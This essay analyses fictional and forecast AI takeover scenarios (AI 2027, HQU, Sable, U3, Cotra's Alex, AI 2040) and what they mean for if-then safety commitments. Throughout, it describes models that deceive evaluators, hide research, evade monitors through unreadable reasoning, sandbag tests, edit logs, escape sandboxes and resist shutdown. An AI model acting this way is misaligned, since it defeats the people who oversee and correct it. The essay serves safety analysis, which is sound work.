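The later steps in this ending are harder for a reader to check. In an appendix, AI 2027 compares forecasting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The early failures are more ordinary. Managers who want to continue accept weak reassurance, warnings go unread, and a company buys the cheaper monitoring system. In another appendix, AI 2027 says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

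### How the slowdown finds its evidence

In the slowdown ending, the faction that wants to race is still strong, and OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down straight away. It first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had been using to communicate. The copies now have to write to each other in English on the company's chat program, where weaker models can read every message. Agent-4 has told many lies, and its copies must separately invent new ones to support the old ones. The alignment team collects these new lies and uses them to train a lie detector. The company's earlier lie detectors raised so many false alarms that people ignored them.

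OpenBrain then brings several dozen vetted outside alignment researchers into the project, which increases its expertise about fivefold and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its past research. Every copy answers that the research is too complicated for humans. When the questioners, who are interpretability experts, press for details, the copies contradict one another because they can't coordinate on a story.

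The team works out from the contradictions and the lie detector that Agent-4 had mostly solved how to read a neural network's internal workings, and had hidden the results so that it could use them to align its successor to itself. OpenBrain's leaders finally accept this as enough evidence and shut Agent-4 down. According to a footnote, it would be far more than enough for most people.

In the slowdown ending, the committee decides to slow down while the evidence is still circumstantial, and that decision makes the measurement possible. This reverses the usual order of an if-then commitment, in which measurement comes first. The team could not have questioned isolated copies of Agent-4 while it was still running the research at full speed with a shared memory. If OpenBrain had promised to act only on proof of misalignment, it would probably never have acted. A useful commitment would have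 to start the investigation on suspicion alone.

The team now tries dozens of research approaches at once. It puts most resources into making models reason in readable English again, as the AIs of 2025 did, without rewarding them for thoughts that look nice. The team builds the resulting model, Safer-1, on the early training of Agent-2 and removes the neuralese, the unreadable internal notes introduced with Agent-3. It also adds software that rewords the model's written thoughts to remove any code hidden in the phrasing. For large tasks, one copy makes the plan, another explains it and a third carries it out.

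Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training environment is largely the same and still rewards deception and power-seeking. But it has to think in text that people can read, so they would soon notice any substantial plotting. The team can also see from its reasoning how it is misaligned. The researchers can try a training method, compare the goals in the model's reasoning with those in the Spec, and try again. After learning what went wrong in many other models, they arrive at Safer-2, the first aligned model in the series. An appendix suggests that the better training method might devote 40 per cent of the training budget to alignment instead of 1 per cent.

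| Model | Date | Aligned? | Can humans read its reasoning? | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September–October 2027 | No, and it schemes | No | Up to 70 times normal |
| Safer-1 | By November 2027 | No | Yes | About 20 times |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Roughly matches Agent-4 in October |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | The researchers accept the safety case | Not fully, but Safer-2 can | 200 times |
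| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Yes, though staff disagree at the time | No | No figure |

One footnote fits badly with the rest. It says the team enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because unassisted humans can't keep up and the team thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. If so, OpenBrain builds the replacement by relying on a model it knows or strongly suspects is hostile, and the plot works only if Agent-4 doesn't sabotage the work.

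The slowdown is also short. Safer-3 no longer reasons openly enough for humans to follow, and by April 2028 the human researchers can't keep up with its successor. The safety case for Safer-4 seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. This is much the same choice the committee makes in the race ending. It turns out well here because Safer-4 is aligned, thanks to work the company did during the few months of slowdown. DeepCent has no such period. The Chinese leadership orders it to adopt a quick alignment method that doesn't reduce performance much, and its next model is misaligned.

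### Who ends up in charge

The slowdown ending solves the alignment problem but leaves largely unsettled who controls the AIs. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The plan works because their chief executives don't sue and instead accept token payments and places in the new structure. The Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

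The committee gives itself control of the Spec. Every change needs its full approval, and the models rank its formal orders above those of any single project leader. Some members are tempted to take over the world. They could do it secretly by training the AIs to be loyal to them while appearing to serve everyone. Readable reasoning protects against this as well, since a team that can spot misaligned thoughts can also spot hidden loyalties. The members also share the logs of their conversations with the models with one another, so nobody can get superhuman help in plotting against the rest.

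Outsiders have no such protection. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller superhuman model that is secretly instructed to improve public opinion of AI. The committee argues over whether the sitting government may use the AIs in the election campaign, then gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election easily. Meanwhile, Safer-4 and DeepCent's misaligned model have divided the resources of space between them and hidden the deal behind a peace treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House about the deal, but the Chinese leaders hear only the cover story. By 2030 most people are rich, China's government has fallen to a coup that the AIs helped to plan, and the United States dominates a world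 government, but only a tiny circle of people controls the AIs.

*AI 2027* repeats in an appendix that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, though it considers the committee's choice to slow down better than the choice to race. It also invites readers to write their own continuations from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

### "Wildly optimistic miracles"

Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superhuman AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking for himself and not the institute, he calls the race ending the only realistic path after the vote on whether to slow down, and says that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He grants that its writers did not mean it to be realistic, but suspects that he finds it even less realistic than they do. He describes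 it as an exercise in hope, and doesn't object to such exercises if they are clearly labeled.

Harms doubts that political leaders would worry much about misalignment. He thinks that because they are used to leading people, they would treat a badly behaved AI as a management problem that calls for better oversight, not a different kind of mind, though he allows that a leader with an engineer's outlook might see it differently. He also expects warnings to be so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. At the moment of the vote, the two endings differ in little besides how seriously the committee takes the warnings, and in the race ending it does more or less what Harms predicts.

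Harms also thinks that a side that stops and rolls back its models would get overtaken. *AI 2027* partly supports this, since DeepCent does catch up. OpenBrain recovers in about a month because five competing companies give up their computing power without a court fight, which may be the luckiest event in the ending. Harms forecasts several companies close together at the front, which would make this harder to arrange, because a company with a model as good as OpenBrain's has much more to lose by giving up its computing power.

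Harms's most technical objection is to how the team arrives at Safer-2. He approves of readable reasoning, of rewording the thoughts and of not training them directly. But he points out that selecting hard for models that seem safe is still what safety researchers call the most forbidden technique, which is training a model against the signal used to catch its misbehavior. If the team tries 50 training methods and keeps the model with the most innocent thoughts, that model may have better goals, or it may have stopped writing down its bad thoughts. The team can't tell which by reading them. Leaving the thoughts out of the training reward makes the second outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the team can only infer that Safer-2 is aligned, even though the story establishes that it is.

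### Why would Agent-4 let itself be shut down?

Harms also thinks that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*. It would see that the committee might shut it down, and would escape from its data centres as a precaution. He expects it to set up dead man's switches, which trigger if someone shuts the model down. He can imagine countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia offering it a home in return for its help.

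Other readers asked Kokotajlo why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its shared memory without a fight. He replied that he had considered the problem but left the story unchanged, and he offered several possible explanations. Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but much weaker at office politics. If it were good enough at politics to win the vote, OpenBrain would keep racing, as in the other ending, so the objection would only make the slowdown less likely. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before Agent-4 could react. Trying to escape earlier, while people were still gathering evidence, would have been extremely risky.

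One reader answered that doing nothing was risky for Agent-4 too, and suggested safer ways to resist. It could plant a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could later deny, or leak embarrassing facts about committee members who wanted to slow down. The reader also asked how staff could plan, write and test the memory lock in secret when Agent-4 ran the company's cybersecurity. Kokotajlo said none of this had happened in the team's tabletop exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He doubted that the backdoor and the staged theft were low-risk, but saw the possibility of leaks as another reason to think the slowdown less likely. He called the objection the best the team had received.

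His replies partly explain why Agent-4 loses the vote, since a model can be a superb researcher and a clumsy politician. They do much less to explain why it has no plan for losing. A backdoor takes hacking skill, and Agent-4 has plenty of it. A footnote in the race ending even says that Agent-4 could more than likely find security holes in the servers it runs on and take control of some of them. It would have the same ability in the slowdown ending. A surprise lock would help only if nobody had discussed it on the company's systems beforehand, and OpenBrain's deliberations had just been on the front page of the *New York Times*.

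In his commentary on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Kokotajlo also admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending. He thinks it would realistically find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping from the data centre.

### Close rivals and a model that resists

The 2026 scenario from the same group as *AI 2027* keeps the original's dates and changes two premises. OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind it instead of three to nine, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

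Competition pushes the companies to sell their strongest models early, because they need customers and investors to pay for more computing power. A hospital network uses one of these models, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication, and Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software run faster. Four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model knew an overdose was possible and didn't tell the engineers. The company takes Neuro-2 off the market and raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while OpenBrain's share is 3 per cent. It then deploys a successor internally because OpenBrain is pulling ahead, even though it can't rule out subtler misalignment.

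By October the public and Congress have seen an AI kill people, so they take the leaked Agent-4 memo more seriously. Under pressure, OpenBrain locks the shared memory, as it does in the original slowdown. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under Department of Energy supervision, with copies isolated from the rest so they can't collude.

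The human scientists find the tests inconclusive, even though Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is hostile. Agent-4 has already edited its own logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3. But the experts conclude in their report that an adversarially misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further training, so the developer would have to start again with a new model. This rules out the remedy that OpenBrain adopts in the race ending. The White House judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy.

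Every step an if-then commitment needs has now taken place. Testers examined the model, officials accepted the ambiguous result, someone with authority gave the order, and OpenBrain obeyed. The order still fails because Agent-4 had expected it. Weeks earlier, while helping to run OpenBrain's security, it had let Chinese hackers steal its weights and covered their tracks. In China it had allied with DeepCent's misaligned model. DeepCent also decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4, but Agent-4 first sends its weights to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November it publishes them everywhere it can and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept, including Russia and India, which is close to what Harms had predicted.

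A developer can promise to shut down only the copies of a model that it controls, so the promise would have to take effect before the model is able to escape. In *AI 2027*, the first warning that a model might be able to escape comes in January, with a finding about Agent-2. By the time Agent-4 is under suspicion, shutting it down removes the United States' most capable model while other countries go on using it.

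The rest of the scenario follows from that. In December an Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the Americans halt their AI research. Agent-4 and DeepCent's model put their odds of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent and offer a deal instead. Humanity survives, but the two models take three-quarters of the resources of space, leaving Earth and the remaining quarter to Elara-3 and the humans it serves. The world's governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing power for a few months to enforce the accompanying arms-control treaty.

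Close rivals make each company more reluctant to pause, but they also give the government an acceptable substitute for Agent-4. The President can order Agent-4 shut down because Elara-3 is nearly as good and more trustworthy, and he then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. In the original story, OpenBrain had no comparable model to fall back on. The 2026 scenario's main author also thinks that early public releases helped by alerting people, and that having more leading companies makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment. He gave little weight to the extra pressure to cut corners, because OpenBrain spends only 3 per cent on alignment even in the original.

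Competition only partly explains the shutdown order. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government reacts more competently, and the order depends directly on the second assumption. The main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is part of the reason Elaris succeeds. He also chose to let the final deal hold partly because a world war would have been harder to model. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's exercises. He can also imagine the United States refusing to negotiate and racing on to win.

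## What happens in other takeover stories when a model surprises its makers?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team suspects Agent-4, and the company's leaders argue about what to do. In two other takeover stories, about models called HQU and Sable, the developer doesn't know what its model can do until it has lost control of it. In two more, about models called U3 and Alex, people see warning signs and the company carries on. This difference matters for if-then commitments because a developer that notices nothing may keep every promise it has made and still lose control, while one that sees the signs might keep control by doing what it promised.

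### A run too small to report

The online essayist Gwern wrote the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to help readers imagine a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from ordinary to unstoppable within days. Gwern used only types of neural networks and effects that machine-learning researchers already knew about. The story's technical steps are specific enough to dispute, but it is comic and sets no date, so it is not a forecast like *AI 2027*.

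The story begins when a reviewer asks a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, how much the results in his paper on software that designs neural networks vary from run to run. He wearily starts another run of his system, HQU. It begins with random computer instructions, tests them on simulated games, and keeps and alters whatever scores best. Over many rounds, it can reinvent the neural network and then methods for training one, though most runs produce nothing useful.

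MoogleBook is bound by a safety agreement called the Taipei Entente, which requires a developer to give a month's notice and get approval from an ethics board before a run above 50,000 petaflop-days (about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations). The threshold is that low because an earlier disaster, the FluttershAI incident, seems to have taken more than 75,000 petaflop-days. The HQU run stays under the threshold, which suits the researcher because he would miss the deadline for answering his reviewer if he had to wait a month.

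The Entente's threshold counts only the computing power used in the run itself. HQU also learns from data that other models have labelled, and it relies on settings and databases that took a great deal of computing power to produce. The threshold leaves this out, so a run below it might now produce a model that would once have needed far more computing power. The researcher considers this a quibble. Karnofsky's tripwires depend on what a model can do, whereas the Entente's depends on the computing power used to train it. A company can easily check computing power before a run starts, but it is only a rough guide to ability.

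At 3 a.m., less than a day into the run, HQU groks a set of tasks. Researchers say a network "groks" when it seems to have finished learning and then suddenly finds a more general solution. HQU now has the concept of itself as an agent in a world. Researchers had expected this only from models at least 100 times larger than the largest in existence, and HQU is small. Colleagues in MoogleBook's European division had found that such leaps could happen much more widely, but the researcher running HQU hadn't read their preprint.

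Nobody is watching the logs when HQU's abilities leap, and watching would make little difference. The graphs average results from a huge range of tasks, so the leap looks like ordinary noise, and the tools for looking inside the network leave much of its activity unexplained. MoogleBook doesn't pause the run to test HQU's abilities. It relies on a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), filtered training data, penalties for unsafe behaviour and an alarm meant to go off if a model gets out. But it also gives HQU live internet access to let it practise on real websites. HQU gets a copy of itself out while the researcher is asleep, and the alarm doesn't go off.

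HQU then overestimates its makers. It assumes that anyone able to train it must keep careful logs and may already be hunting for it. Hiding for years would give it better odds if nobody had noticed, but a hunt would destroy a single copy, so it decides to move fast. Meanwhile, the researcher oversleeps, and MoogleBook has no auditor who might have wondered why one session in a nearly perfect run ended with a score of zero.

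MoogleBook fails at measurement, one of the four steps in an if-then commitment, but it breaks no promise. The outcome of Gwern's story would be the same even under a stricter Entente that counted all the computing power behind HQU. The ethics board would then have had to judge a small run of an unreliable system when experts believed the dangerous ability was far off, and it could easily have approved the run. A promise about abilities would have had a better chance of working, but only if someone had tested HQU every few hours, because the whole sequence from start to escape takes about a day.

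### The careful laboratory

Gwern also includes a developer that takes far more precautions. A few days later, strange patterns in markets and on social media activate LevAIthan, a national laboratory's model about 100 times the size of HQU. Its builders have split it into many smaller models, each less capable than a human, which must pass on their results in English or program code. The builders randomly replace some of these models with humans or frozen versions. A secret code would fail whenever a human replaced one of the models, so auditors can read everything that matters.

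Relying on people for part of the work limits how fast it can go. Gwern invokes Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people must do a tenth of the work at human pace, the job can't go more than ten times as fast, however fast the machines do the rest.

LevAIthan takes hours to reach a conclusion, then advises staff in its summary to push the big red button. The managers who read this have no authority to push it, but they are authorised to check for a false alarm before telling their superiors, so they rerun the whole analysis and start auditing the records. The escaped model destroys LevAIthan before they finish. LevAIthan measured the danger correctly, but its managers didn't recognise the result in time, and nobody with the power to decide ever heard about it. The managers acted in good faith, but following their procedure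 took a day they didn't have. OpenBrain's executives, by contrast, have a motive to call the evidence against Agent-4 circumstantial.

Two days later, investigators realise that somebody is using far more computing power than the Entente allows without notification. The next day, parts of the internet carry out old shutdown plans. Companies that obey regulations go offline, but the model keeps most of its network. It has also taken over a billionaire's private supercomputer, which has slightly too little memory for its owner to have to report it. The shutdown does not stop the model, and humanity dies out.

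### Sable's overnight test

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is a story about a company called Galvanic. According to the chapter summaries in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic has just finished training Sable, a reasoning model that has a lasting memory, thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words, and works better the more machines it runs on at once. To see what Sable can do, Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Its task is a set of hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved question about prime numbers.

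The size of that test accounts for the jump. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario*, the notes to a 40-minute video version of the story, gives the book's arithmetic. Each chip produces 100 lists of numbers a second, so the night's total is 200,000 chips × 100 lists × 57,600 seconds, or about 1.15 trillion lists. If each list were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think a trillion words. The chips also share what they learn. The training method is new, so nobody knows in advance what Sable will be able to do.

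Sable's training is already over when the new ability appears, about an hour into the test. A company that had tested Sable for dangerous abilities on a few hundred chips would have examined a weaker model than the one that ran that night.

Galvanic trains its models not to escape, using half a dozen methods that it has checked on earlier models. But Sable does so much thinking about how to think that its reasoning turns into something like a new language. The monitors look for dangerous thoughts in their old form and miss them in the new one. Sable's reasoning resembles Agent-3's neuralese in *AI 2027*, except that OpenBrain knew its staff could no longer read the model's thoughts, while Galvanic believes its monitors still work.

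Sable expects Galvanic to train it further on the night's successful answers, and it shapes its work so that this training will pass its aims on to later copies. It proves a few modest theorems. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't, because that would attract attention. In the morning the engineers are pleased with the results and carry out the training. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies of Sable they run begin working together and steal the model's weights.

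Galvanic's failure is also one of measurement. On the same night, its monitors can't detect the dangerous reasoning and its test scores understate what Sable can do. Galvanic follows its own practice of training models against escape and checking that its methods work, but it has checked them only on models that think differently from Sable.

A promise to test every model before release wouldn't have helped much, since Sable was already hiding its ability. It later secretly substituted its own version of Sable-mini, the smaller model that Galvanic was preparing for the public, so Galvanic would have learned nothing about the version it released by testing the original. The company would have needed a promise that took effect before the overnight run. It could, for example, have promised to raise the number of chips in stages, from 2,000 to 20,000 and so on, and to stop when it could no longer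 show that its monitors understood what they were reading.

Sable later spreads a virus that gives people cancer, and six months later a tenth of the world's population is dead. The survivors depend on Sable-mini to design their treatment and on robots to replace the missing workers. Three years after the overnight test, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself and rapidly becomes a superintelligence.

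### How readers judged Sable and Galvanic

SuperSummary's commentary treats Galvanic as an example of competition rewarding speed over safety, because the company releases Sable before solving the problems of understanding and containing it. Yudkowsky and Soares see Galvanic as more careful than that. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a note on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, places the company "on the more paranoid end of the spectrum". They say they gave it AI supervisors and honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave, set as traps) because readers might otherwise think Sable succeeded only because the story was cynical about AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse.

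Both descriptions fit the plot, since Galvanic works hard to prevent an escape but allows only a few days between the first test of an unprecedented method and a commercial release. A slower company would have had more time to find out what happened that night, though its monitors would have been no better at detecting it.

Scott Alexander's review for Astral Codex Ten helps explain why nobody at Galvanic gets a warning. He and most other people in AI safety hope to get closer to dangerous AI, understand the threat better and then decide what to do. If-then commitments depend on something like that hope. MIRI, as Alexander describes it, doesn't expect a "warning shot" clear enough to justify waiting, so it wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable. The story illustrates MIRI's worry because by the time there is anything to see, Sable is hiding it. Alexander notes that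 the story comes with suitable caveats about being only an example.

Other reviewers objected to how much the book relies on stories. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but "not well developed", and described the Sable chapters as a near-future sci-fi scenario. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that it offers vague theory and parables instead and spends a third of its length on Sable. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that they don't fully explain. She was judging the whole book, but a sceptic could say the same of Sable's sudden jump, which depends on a new training method happening to work far better than anyone expected on the very night Galvanic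 first tries it at scale.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this objection in a coda to the story. They say that the training techniques, Galvanic's safety measures and Sable's strategy are speculative illustrations, and that events are unlikely to unfold exactly this way. They predict only that humanity stands no chance against a superintelligent AI if companies and countries keep racing to build one. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Nobody can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that the human will lose.

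The chess comparison is partly fair, but someone who plays Stockfish already knows how strong it is. Galvanic's staff don't know how strong Sable is, and the plot depends on their not finding out in time. If the jump took six months instead of one night, a superintelligence might still win, but Galvanic would have many more chances to notice it coming. The comparison therefore can't support the story's assumption about speed. The coda also leaves the critics with a reasonable complaint, because if every detail may be wrong while the prediction stands, readers can't test the prediction by checking the details.

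AI in Context's video version keeps the plot but drops the shared mind spread over 200,000 chips. Its Sable is a collection of separate copies that reason in tokens, the pieces of text that current language models work with. The video's makers wanted to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough, not to criticise the book's realism. But a monitor has a much better chance of following tokens than a new private language, so the video needs another reason for Galvanic's alarms to fail.

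### Companies that see the signs

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a story much closer to *AI 2027*. Joshua Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research who used to work at METR, according to The Trajectory's podcast episode *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*. His fictional company trains a model called U3 through repeated rounds of self-improvement, and U3 quickly automates the company's research. Concerns arise about U3's goals and about internal reasoning that people can't follow, but the company largely ignores these concerns amid intense commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 appears cooperative while covertly gaining control of the company's systems. The company fails to act on the first warning signs, much as OpenBrain's leaders do when they refuse to suspend Agent-4.

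In Clymer's story, competition keeps the company from stopping. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) instead assumes that the company won't stop and examines what would follow. Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to change the world through an explosion of scientific and technical research.

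### Cotra's three assumptions

Cotra argues that AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold. The first, "racing forward", is that companies aggressively train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that a method similar to those of 2022, in which people reward a model for doing well on a wide variety of tasks, will keep working until models can advance science by themselves. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use but take only basic, obvious precautions against a takeover.

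She considers the assumption about technique plausible. She adopts the other two without claiming to believe them, because in her experience conversations about takeover get stuck on how people would respond to warning signs. Fixing the response in advance lets her ask what would happen if nobody made a special effort. Her conclusion therefore depends on all three assumptions. Someone who accepts a 70 per cent risk under those assumptions, but sees only a 20 per cent chance that they all hold, should put the risk from this route at 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 per cent.

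She stipulated that her fictional developer, Magma, would never pause, so its conduct is no evidence that a real company would behave the same way. Her reasoning about what safety tests can reveal depends much less on that stipulation.

### Magma gets the ability it wanted

Magma trains a single model, Alex, in one giant run, aiming for a model that can do everything a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do on a computer. After that, it practises on mathematics, games, programming and business advice, with rewards from human judges or automatic scores. In Cotra's main forecast, companies instead improve their models continuously over many years, with no clean line between training and use. She chose the simpler version because it is easier to explain and because she gave it a real chance of happening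 soon.

Alex's abilities grow during training, as Magma intends, rather than in an overnight leap like HQU's or Sable's. Magma is surprised later by how Alex uses them. One of these abilities is situational awareness, an understanding of what Alex is, who is training it and how they decide on its rewards. Alex learns this from its data and from working with people, and Magma encourages it because this makes Alex a more useful assistant. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect the marking.

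Magma tests only Alex's behaviour. If researchers catch Alex saying something deceptive, they add similar situations to its training, penalise the deception, and then check on fresh examples whether the problem has gone. Cotra expects this to work on everything the researchers can understand and test for. Eventually no test they can devise shows Alex lying, breaking the law or causing harm. Magma then deploys Alex because it meets the acceptable standards of safety and ethics that Magma requires before deployment.

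### Why passing the tests proves little

Cotra argues that training will push Alex towards selective dishonesty because its judges make mistakes. When a judge believes something false and Alex knows better, an honest answer earns a lower reward than the answer the judge wants to hear. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she suggests, Alex would have done better by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Modern judges presumably have blind spots too, so a model that is dishonest only when this earns a higher reward will score better than one that is always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

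More careful judges would reduce the number of situations in which dishonesty is rewarded, but Alex would then learn those judges' blind spots. Testers could also set traps for Alex, but this would reward it for working out whether it was in a trap. Even if Magma somehow removed every situation that rewards dishonesty, the honest strategy would only earn as much reward as the dishonest one, so training would not favor honesty.

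Some researchers have told Cotra that honesty may be a simpler strategy, and that training might arrive at it even if it scores slightly worse. She isn't convinced by the arguments she has heard, because they require a training process strong enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to find a strategy that predictably scores higher. She thinks it would be reckless to count on that. Whether training favours simple, honest strategies is an empirical question that her reasoning can't settle.

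Cotra agrees with others that Alex might really want to help people. But to keep earning high rewards, a kind Alex would also have had to play the training game, so it would have behaved in the lab just like an Alex that wanted something else. Magma can therefore learn little from its tests. Suppose an honest model would pass them 99 per cent of the time, and a deceptive model that recognises tests would pass 98 per cent of the time. After a pass, someone who began at even odds would be only 50.3 per cent confident that the model was honest (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98)).

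### Warning signs that teach patience

In Cotra's scenario, hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex do research for Magma after deployment. Their work pays for more chips and produces better methods, which lets Magma run still more copies of a better model. The staff soon can't follow what is happening, and Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can now reward Alex only for broad results, such as rising profits. At some point Alex can expect to gain more by taking control of its own rewards than by earning them, and Cotra thinks it would probably want control even if it cared about something other than reward.

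Magma may catch Alex trying something alarming, such as getting round its security measures. It responds as it always has, by penalising the behaviour, looking for similar cases in the records and training those out as well. Staff then detect far fewer incidents. But the easiest way for Alex to avoid penalties is to try nothing until it is sure to succeed, so the training selects for patience.

Magma measures the warning signs and responds by retraining its model. But it treats the incident as an ordinary fault to correct and fails to recognize it as evidence that the model would take control if it could. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain similarly retrains Agent-4 until the warnings stop, although some of its researchers object.

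Cotra thinks Magma's staff could make this mistake without being foolish. Researchers will find fewer and fewer problems over time whether safety training works or models learn to anticipate the tests, so people who disagree about the risk could look at the same results for years and each feel vindicated. She also expects pressure to read ambiguous results hopefully, because a model like Alex could help cure diseases and give its owner a huge commercial or military advantage. She warns that undeniable evidence might come only months before a takeover attempt, or after one.

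### If Magma had kept a different promise

In Cotra's story, Magma keeps its promise to deploy Alex only after it passes the safety tests, and the takeover happens anyway. If Magma had promised to stop training at a stated level of ability, and had kept its word, Alex would never have become able to defeat humanity, provided that the level was low enough. The racing assumption would then be false, and Cotra's conclusion would no longer follow. Clymer's story would probably change too, because a company that halted over reasoning it couldn't follow would not have handed its research to U3. In both stories, good behaviour in tests would still not reveal a capable model's goals, so a developer that had paused would need another way to learn them before it could safely resume.

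Cotra doubted that a pause would happen. She had the impression that many safety researchers hoped companies would push ahead until they reached a dangerous zone and then become more careful, but she was substantially less optimistic. If it is possible to build enormously powerful AI, she expected somebody to try, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. The assumption of a naive safety effort could then become accurate too, as the least careful companies pulled ahead. The essay doesn't give her full reasons for this view. She also thought that countries and companies might coordinate if they prepared for it and agreed on the danger, and she didn't claim that avoiding a takeover is inherently very hard.

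She was still discussing the problem in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025. Companies were by then saying that they would redirect resources to alignment and security once AI began to speed up their research. Wiblin points out in his introduction that none had committed to moving a specific share of their AI labour, and that competitive pressure at that stage could be irresistible. A company could therefore move 1 per cent of its AI labour to safety work and say that it had kept its promise.

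## Which scenarios show limits on AI development holding?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a deal to limit AI development lasts eleven years. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the scenario's launch post, it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Four of the five people behind *AI 2027* wrote this second scenario with two new colleagues and released it on 9 July 2026 under the subtitle "Plan A".

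*Plan A* recommends the deal and predicts what would follow from it, but doesn't predict that governments will make it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but chose not to be listed as a co-author, explains the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever it has a reason to. *Plan A* assumes that an American president would pause, just as Cotra assumed that her fictional developer never would, and neither assumption is evidence about real people. *Plan A* is more useful as a test of whether a limit, once adopted, could survive a rival that cheats and a model that surprises its developers.

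### How the deal comes about

Kokotajlo describes the early years of the story in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In 2027 and 2028, AI agents still need people to manage them, but the companies grow richer. AI starts to disrupt more jobs and becomes the main issue in the 2028 election. Kokotajlo suspects that reality will move a bit faster.

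Several scares then convince the government that it can't control AI while the race continues. Alexander calls them "Mythos moments", after an Anthropic model. Analysts insist that if America slows down alone, China will continue its research and gain a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes joint rules to Beijing.

China accepts the limits partly because it has the same fears and partly because it is losing, and an enforced tie is better for it than defeat. The second reason depends on the United States being well ahead in 2029, as it is in the story, because China would have less to gain from a tie if it had caught up.

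The deal begins with a frightened government, and no company prompts it by reporting that its model has crossed a capability threshold. The two countries act about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have appeared.

### What companies have to stop doing

In AI 2040 Plan A, the world first pauses all new training runs. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, explains that companies may keep running their existing models and that inspectors probably check only that nobody is training new ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called total research transparency.

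Companies then have to publish their models' architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, along with what goes on in their research data centres. The rule doesn't cover the data centres that serve customers, so customers keep their privacy. Companies also keep their model weights closed, since anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.

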